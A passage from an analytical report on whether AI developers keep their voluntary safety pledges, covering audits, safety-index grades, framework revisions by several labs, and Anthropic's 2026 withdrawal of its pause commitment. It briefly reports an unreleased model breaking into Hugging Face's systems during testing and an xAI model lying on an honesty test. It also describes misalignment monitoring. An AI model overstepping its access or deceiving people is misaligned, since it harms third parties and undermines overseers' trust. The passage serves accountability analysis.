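Some large clients penalized asset managers that dropped climate commitments. People's Pension, a British fund, moved about £20 billion from State Street to the French manager Amundi after State Street left Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses companies to cut emissions. In a case study for PRI (2025), a responsible-investment body, the fund said it gave considerable weight to stewardship, meaning how a manager votes and uses its influence as a shareholder. The money was in index funds, which hold much the same shares whoever runs them, so stewardship was one of the few ways in which managers differed.

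Two Dutch pension funds withdrew money from BlackRock in late 2025. PFZW withdrew about €14 billion but kept using some BlackRock money-market funds, and PME withdrew €5 billion, according to SDG News' *Dutch Pension Fund PME Pulls €5bn From BlackRock Over Climate Alignment* (2025). PME cited its climate beliefs, but it also wanted fewer managers and expected to save on fees. BlackRock replied that it still managed more than €350 billion for Dutch clients, so the withdrawals were roughly 5% of its Dutch business. It had also attracted $129 billion of net new business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first nine months of the year.

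Small customers can react too, if switching is easy. *Some Don't Like it Hot* (Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier, 2024) compared French households' bank deposits with campaigns against banks that financed fossil fuels. Banks with a worse environmental reputation received fewer deposits, but mostly after February 2017, when a new rule required a customer's new bank to handle the account transfer for free. Depositors in richer, better-educated and greener areas had started to leave earlier. The campaigns were about what the banks financed rather than broken promises, but the study shows that disapproval can exist for years before a company loses business over it.

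Customers can switch shops even more easily. The American retailer Target announced in January 2025 that it was retreating from its diversity commitments. Visits to its stores had been at least 5% above the previous year's level, but in the next three weeks they were between 3.9% and 8.6% below it, according to Retail Brew's *Foot traffic fell at Target after it backtracked on DEI* (2025). Visits to Costco, which kept its commitments, rose. Visits to Walmart also fell after a similar retreat, although it faced a less organised boycott. Fortune (2025) cautioned that there was no hard proof that the reversal was the main cause of Target's losses.

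### Why AI developers may face different consequences

In these cases, dropping a pledge hurt a company when people noticed and some of them could easily take their business elsewhere. Measuring the outcome mattered most for pledges that a company could fail to meet without announcing it.

Changes to AI safety policies are much easier to notice than changes to climate targets. Few developers have frontier safety frameworks, and researchers and bloggers closely compare successive versions. Anthropic has to record its changes publicly, so a promise to pause development could hardly disappear from its policy unnoticed, the way 320 emissions targets disappeared from CDP's survey.

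It is harder to measure whether an AI developer follows its own policy than to measure a company's emissions. Emissions have a common unit, and King and Lenox had government data on thousands of factories. Nobody has a comparable inventory of dangerous AI capabilities, and developers run many of the relevant tests themselves. Lu, who co-wrote the emissions study, told the sustainability news site Trellis that climate targets need the agreed standards, legal enforcement and independent expert scrutiny that financial reporting already has. AI safety has some of the scrutiny but few agreed standards. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice when a developer openly rewrites a promise than when it keeps the wording but does less than it promised, which penalises candour, as happens with emissions.

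Customers probably have less influence over AI developers than pension funds have over index fund managers. AI models differ in ability and price, and a buyer who cares about those will not leave because a developer drops a safety pledge that mostly protects other people. Employees may have more influence, since skilled researchers are scarce and some joined a company because of its safety practices. Regulators could do what the nuclear regulator did in places where laws have built on the companies' frameworks, but only if they can check what happens inside a developer.

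An AI developer that wants a joint limit on AI also needs its rivals to believe it will keep its word, and they can refuse to sign or insist on inspections if they don't. A company that misses an emissions target does not usually need its competitors to believe its next one. The corporate studies found that companies usually escape punishment, but none measured this kind of penalty, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals would trust an AI developer that had dropped a pledge.

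## How far AI developers have kept and changed their commitments

Anyone checking whether AI developers have kept their commitments has to rely mostly on what the developers publish. The broadest checks so far are an academic audit of the 2023 White House pledges and a regular scorecard from an advocacy group.

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The commitments contain no test for whether a company has kept them, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each of the eight commitments. The commitment to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme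 to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to the staff who need it.

Two researchers independently judged every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgments and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The order at the top means little, because a single yes-or-no judgment separates OpenAI from Anthropic.

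Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, where the average was 92%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without saying so. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights. The low score on weights is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promise. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell which companies protect their weights, so keeping this promise does little for a company's reputation.

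High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. They have commercial reasons to advertise this anyway, so under Guzman's theory reporting it should earn them little trust.

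The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, some of the apparent compliance would have happened without the pledges.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The audit stops at the end of 2024, before most of the retreats that critics complain about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent but depends more on opinion. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence went up to 3 June 2026 and came mainly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their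 grades. This fourth edition was still the latest on the institute's home page in early December.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
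| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in December, and its framework still got the highest grade of the nine.

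The grades reflect reviewers' opinions of a company's practices, so a company that promises a lot and later weakens its commitments can outscore one that never promised much. DeepSeek, for example, received a failing grade even though it has no published framework to weaken.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute warned that it could not verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

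Neither the audit nor the index can show whether anyone's trust in these companies changed. The reviewer's remark about undermined frameworks comes closest, but it is one person's judgment, and the reviewers don't have to decide whether to sign an agreement with Anthropic. To detect a loss of trust, researchers would need to question the same rivals or regulators before and after a company changed its commitments, or compare the terms they demanded before and after.

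The wording of the promises is firmer evidence of what the companies did. A company can tighten a promise, clarify it, add a condition to it or delete it. It can also leave the wording unchanged but fail to do what the promise requires, which is a breach if the promise applied to the situation.

### Conditions that depend on rivals

Under the first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it replaced this rule. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

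The change on high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards worked well enough. The clause about rivals was new. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other developers' models on three conditions. The overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers' and explain why they are.

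Under these requirements, OpenAI would break the framework if it made a secret adjustment or matched a competitor that had no safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the requirements. It also only has to be more careful than the rival it is responding to, so its safeguards can fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

One of the index's reviewers thought all the developers' frameworks were weak in that none required strict application if competitors did not follow similar practices. The panel warned of a race to the bottom. If each company's restraint depends on the others', a lapse by one can free the rest from their commitments.

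Such a condition also has advantages. A company may find it too hard to keep a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do, and if it admits this in advance, it is less likely to break its word later. The clause suggests that OpenAI would find restraint easier if its rivals were restrained too, which is useful for them to know when considering a joint limit. It doesn't show that OpenAI would keep to that limit if it could secretly get ahead.

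### Promises that companies deleted

The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. In the first version, a model would have reached the critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the new version's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and monitoring for violations.

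Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from acting. Terms of service govern what customers do with a model after its release, whereas the old persuasion category could have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so OpenAI's deletion was not simply part of an industry trend.

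In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a list of applications it had pledged in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves it free to decide whether a particular weapons project is acceptable. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Google DeepMind among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had also reversed earlier bans on military use.

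According to Downs and Jones, Google's deletion of its weapons pledge should mainly affect expectations about promises subject to the same pressure. Defence contracts and a changing view of national security made the weapons pledge harder to keep. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities is hard to keep mainly because testing can delay a release. Someone who relied on Google's testing promise therefore had limited reason for alarm, unless they took the deletion as a sign that Google drops any principle that loses it business.

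Google's promise to pause is closer to what a joint limit on AI would require. Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take extra measures to keep the model from passing the danger level unprotected. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google releases a model once "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The index's reviewers concluded that Google had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and the institute could not identify a body that could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

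In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any system that reached its critical threshold until it could make the system less dangerous. The reviewers found that Meta, too, had backed away from its pause commitment. Its current framework, from April 2026, lets the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk order more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. It does not specify what power the board has over that decision.

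At both companies, the new text makes it harder for an outsider to identify a breach. Outsiders can in principle check whether a company kept a promise to stop at a threshold, but a company that promises that a suitable person will judge the risk acceptable keeps its promise whenever that person approves.

### Clarifications before and after the fact

Some revisions make a commitment easier to rely on. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also welcomed the attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) during OpenAI's internal use of the model. But it criticized the text for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and said the text therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

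A clarification is more suspicious when a company issues it just as the company needs it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the wording was clear. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

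Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

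If Gallagher is right, Google probably broke its promise or at least gave a misleading account of how it kept that promise. But the inference rests on timing and test scores, and Google may have done the required work without publishing it. Nobody outside the two companies had the authority to settle either dispute. Treaties often have the same problem, but the other parties to a treaty can at least insist on their own reading of the text.

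### Late and missing frameworks

Missed deadlines are the clearest failures because they leave little room for interpretation. The companies that made the Seoul pledges in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. That month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft made up largely of placeholders. It published a more complete version on 20 August 2025, six months late. Mistral, another signatory, still had no public framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

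xAI's framework contained an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things that contradict what they believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objected that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it can carry out tasks for its users, as coding models do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

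Whether xAI broke its commitment by releasing the coding model depends on how much flexibility it had allowed itself. In its framework, xAI sets a numerical limit but also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular test identifies, and it names nobody responsible for making that judgment. A reader who noticed only the limit would have thought the promise much stronger than it was.

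The August 2025 version of xAI's framework was still current when evidence collection for the index ended in June 2026. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

These failures should have damaged xAI's credibility less than similar ones would damage Anthropic's, because xAI's thin framework and late start had given others little reason to trust it. But xAI's precise limit was still informative, because the company gave up almost nothing by announcing it and within a week found a reason not to apply it.

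### Tighter rules and a costly test

Companies have also added commitments. Google DeepMind's framework now covers models that might evade human control, and some of its safeguards apply to high-risk internal uses as well as public releases. Meta's April 2026 framework covers loss of control and describes in more detail how the company identifies risks. The same documents that weakened the promises to pause also widened the range of dangers the companies say they will examine. Counting frameworks as "weakened" or "strengthened" would hide this, because a company can test for more dangers while becoming less committed to stopping when it finds one.

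OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is more informative than most of these texts, because following its framework meant slowing its own work. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

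OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and increases the computing power needed by about 20%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

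On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had a strong temptation to classify the model as less dangerous and carry on, so in Guzman's theory, accepting a delay instead should raise its credibility. But the delay lasted only weeks, as OpenAI had released the model by 22 September. A company that accepts a short delay might still refuse one that lasted a year and let a rival take the lead.

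Embarrassment over a recent failure also partly motivated OpenAI. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring substantially tightened OpenAI's precautions, but it came after the existing ones had failed to prevent the break-in.

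In November OpenAI went further and let four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot, which includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. If the assessors can report what they find, they could answer questions that Wang and colleagues had to leave open, such as whether a company that publishes nothing about a safeguard has one. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and the pilot does not yet have a track record.

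OpenAI may soon replace the framework it followed in August. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. It does not appear to have published a finished version by early December. The new text could turn the summer's monitoring rules into lasting commitments. It could also relax the requirement that had just forced OpenAI to slow down, and rival companies would have no say in either decision.

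## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic's rivals had no say when it withdrew its promise to pause, which was the part of its framework that most resembled a joint limit on AI. Outsiders can follow this change more closely than most because Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, and several of its employees publicly argued with critics about what the promise had meant.

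### How the wording changed

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to protect them. Williams and Freund traced how the exceptions grew. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

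Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

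Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
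| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to stop; weigh risks against benefits and publish the reasoning | Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |

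Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It argued that the main danger at this level was users getting around the safeguards on public models, not theft by the few employees capable of it.

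Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a unilateral commitment. More demanding measures, such as security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, became industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

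Williams and Freund described the withdrawal as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

One of the new conditions resembles a joint limit. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic must match their safeguards and delay its own models until it has done so. The duty does not apply if even one of these competitors falls short. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

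In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous of those it uses only internally. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk.

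### What Anthropic has changed since

Readers asked Anthropic to clarify version 3.0, and it responded within six weeks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This did not restore any of the earlier commitment to pause, and Anthropic described the new sentence as a clearer statement of a freedom it already had.

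Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust a veto over the choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Two changes in July may matter more than their length suggests. One redefines a highly capable model, which determines when the promises to delay apply. Under the April wording, a model could qualify if AI had doubled the rate of AI progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Under the July wording, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold is not crossed if the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI, but AI kept it at the old speed. Only the April wording could have counted this as crossing the threshold. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration,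 and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect it, but the new definition makes the promises to delay harder to trigger.

The July version also narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports. In February Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, and relied on those staff to object if the public version left out too much. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted copy. The company gave its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons.

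### The case for the change

Anthropic explained in February that it had expected its danger thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but tests of its models were too ambiguous for that. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organization, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

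The policy was beginning to constrain Anthropic when it was rewritten. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. It published a report on that risk anyway, but version 3.0 of the policy removed the obligation. The timing is consistent with both Anthropic's complaint that the thresholds were badly designed and the possibility that the company dropped a promise as it became harder to keep.

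The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He had helped to devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk, because staff had a strong reason not to find a model dangerous if that finding could force the company to stop for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the required standards by then without a pause or something equally drastic, and he did not think a unilateral pause would be wise. He expected some competitors close behind to see it as an opportunity, and thought governments might consider Anthropic alarmist.

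Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a core goal. He said the aims had been to push companies to improve their safeguards, to try out practices that legislators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

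Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, agreed with a commentator who thought voluntary promises to slow down had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but no longer did. Bowman acknowledged that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

The argument that others did not follow Anthropic's example is stronger for governments than for rival companies. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and both Google DeepMind and Meta later wrote conditional promises to pause. But governments never adopted regulation that would have required all of these companies to stop at the same point. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, thought other companies had adopted the substance of the idea only to a limited extent, however.

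Even the critics accepted that changing the commitment openly was better than breaking it silently. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. Williams and Freund thought that leaving the promise in place and then invoking the exception would have been worse, because the company would have had a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger.

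### The case against it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he argued that a company that breaks a promise should still answer for having made it. Much of the public argument overlooked that breaking the old promise could do harm even if the new policy is better.

Mowshowitz made the same argument at greater length. He held that breaking a promise should have consequences even when there is a good reason for it, though how severe they should be depends on the circumstances. He thought Anthropic had made it harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments in the future. He expected other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who wanted to move ahead regardless to feel encouraged. He also thought outsiders should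 treat Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent.

He disputed that the new policy merely clarified the old exception. The exception had applied when a rival reached a threshold first and Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic could reach the threshold first, even if it added a lot to the danger.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagreed most clearly about whether people should be angry. Karnofsky hoped readers would judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz thought the expectation of anger was what had enforced the commitment. If people followed Karnofsky's advice, a company would lose nothing by dropping a promise whenever it could make a reasonable case for doing so, and rivals would have little reason to rely on the promise beforehand.

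Karnofsky answered that revising the policy had been difficult. He had started pushing for the new version in February 2025, and getting it took a year of hard work. This internal resistance may well have protected the old commitment for a while, but outsiders could not see it, so it could hardly have made the commitment more credible to them.

### What Anthropic promised, and to whom

The policy's text partly supports both sides. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its policy, and it followed its own procedure. But it did not use the exception it had written for this kind of problem. In version 3.0 it described a world in which it paused while careless rivals raced ahead, and added that "this situation has not yet arisen". The exception would have required Anthropic to acknowledge that AI had become seriously dangerous and to campaign for regulation on that basis. In Rosendorff and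 Milner's terms, the exception was an escape clause with a penalty for using it, and Anthropic avoided the penalty by amending the policy instead.

Karnofsky considered the alternative of keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He leaned against this but did not think it would obviously have been wrong.

Anthropic made its pause commitment to the public in general, so nobody had signed anything in return. Anthropic had also joined the Seoul pledge, but the pledge's wording allowed signatories to change course.

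Employees had made the promise sound firmer in conversation. Habryka said staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In a written exchange, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions under which the company had committed to pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

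After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of the critic's original question, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would stop, and lines it could move did not answer that. Hubinger had also cited a promise to set conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached ASL-3. That promise closely resembles the one Anthropic dropped in March 2025, two months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

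Hubinger seems to have believed what he told others, since he had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Karnofsky, by Habryka's own account, had always described the commitment more cautiously. The staff apparently disagreed about what they had promised, and outsiders heard the stronger version more often. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

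The timing is more awkward for Anthropic than the wording, because for about a year outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were already discussing how to replace. According to Thomas, many staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the full promise in its opening sentence, where it stayed for another nine months. The early discussions were not yet a decision, and Mowshowitz reported that the board had approved the change only very recently.

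### Who relied on the promise

Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few critics could give specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that people had based career decisions on the commitment but did not name anyone.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, thought that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments might have accepted stricter regulation. He also thought it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that Anthropic had used the commitments to raise money from safety-conscious investors.

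Thomas answered him point by point. He expected that staff had used the policy to dismiss criticism, but thought people were reading too much into Hubinger's exchange. He said the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of Anthropic not pushing AI capabilities forward. He disagreed about regulation, saying the voluntary commitments were meant to show legislators that such rules could work. He declined to discuss fundraising. He also wrote that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including on his own part.

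This is the best evidence of reliance, because Thomas works for Anthropic, supported the new policy and had good reason to downplay the problem. It shows that the promise helped the company recruit, but it doesn't show how many people joined because of it. Under Helfer's test for opportunism, it means Anthropic had already received some of the benefits of the promise when it withdrew it.

Habryka claimed that the reliance went much further. He said that people worried about AI had to choose around 2023 between campaigning for an immediate slowdown and building a system of tests and conditional commitments. He estimated that roughly 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into the second plan, including organizations such as METR that could develop the tests. Others in the discussion thought he was overstating this, and a METR employee said that its main purpose had always been to measure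 how dangerous AI systems were. If Habryka is even partly right, much of the harm fell on people who had never dealt with Anthropic directly.

### Researchers and staff

Examples of lost trust are easy to find among people who work on AI safety, though the overall loss is hard to measure. Ruben Bloom, who belongs to the same online community as Habryka, recalled that Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, he said, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and now Anthropic had withdrawn that policy's pause commitment too. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never formally promised to stay behind the frontier. For someone in Bloom's position, the repeated reversals matter more than whether the promise was formal, as Helfer argued of states that keep leaving treaties.

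Others did not lose trust in the pause commitment because they had never trusted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Williams and Freund were less concerned than some others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. These reactions fit the theories of reputation.

One reader of Mowshowitz's article had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value, but was also distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking a promise more than they punished OpenAI, which had promised less. A developer watching this might conclude that it is safer to promise nothing.

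Some researchers have left Anthropic or turned against it. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

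These complaints are mainly about racing, and the withdrawn promise is at most a background concern. A company that is racing would probably lose such people whether or not it had once promised to pause. No public data show whether resignations rose after February or whether candidates became more likely to turn Anthropic down, so the effect of the withdrawal can't be separated from the effect of racing.

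### Rivals

Rivals' opinions of Anthropic's credibility matter most for a future agreement, but there is almost no direct evidence of them. No rival has yet had to show whether it would accept Anthropic's word on a binding joint limit.

Anthropic's rewrite may also have led other developers to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund had warned that they might use it as an excuse to do so, because many had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In April 2026, within ten weeks of the change, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks that let their own managers decide whether to proceed. The timing fits the warning, but both companies faced the same competitive pressure as Anthropic and may already have been planning the changes. OpenAI had added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, so Anthropic was not the first to make its restraint depend on what other developers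 did.

If Google and Meta followed Anthropic's example, it would mean that promising to pause had become less normal in the industry, not that they trusted Anthropic less. Every company's commitments would then be weaker, and Anthropic's reputation relative to its rivals might hardly change.

Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative. This may be the most useful statement in the dispute for a rival considering a joint limit. It is consistent with the company's stated reason for the rewrite, and a rival could test it by offering such a pause.

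### Legislators and customers

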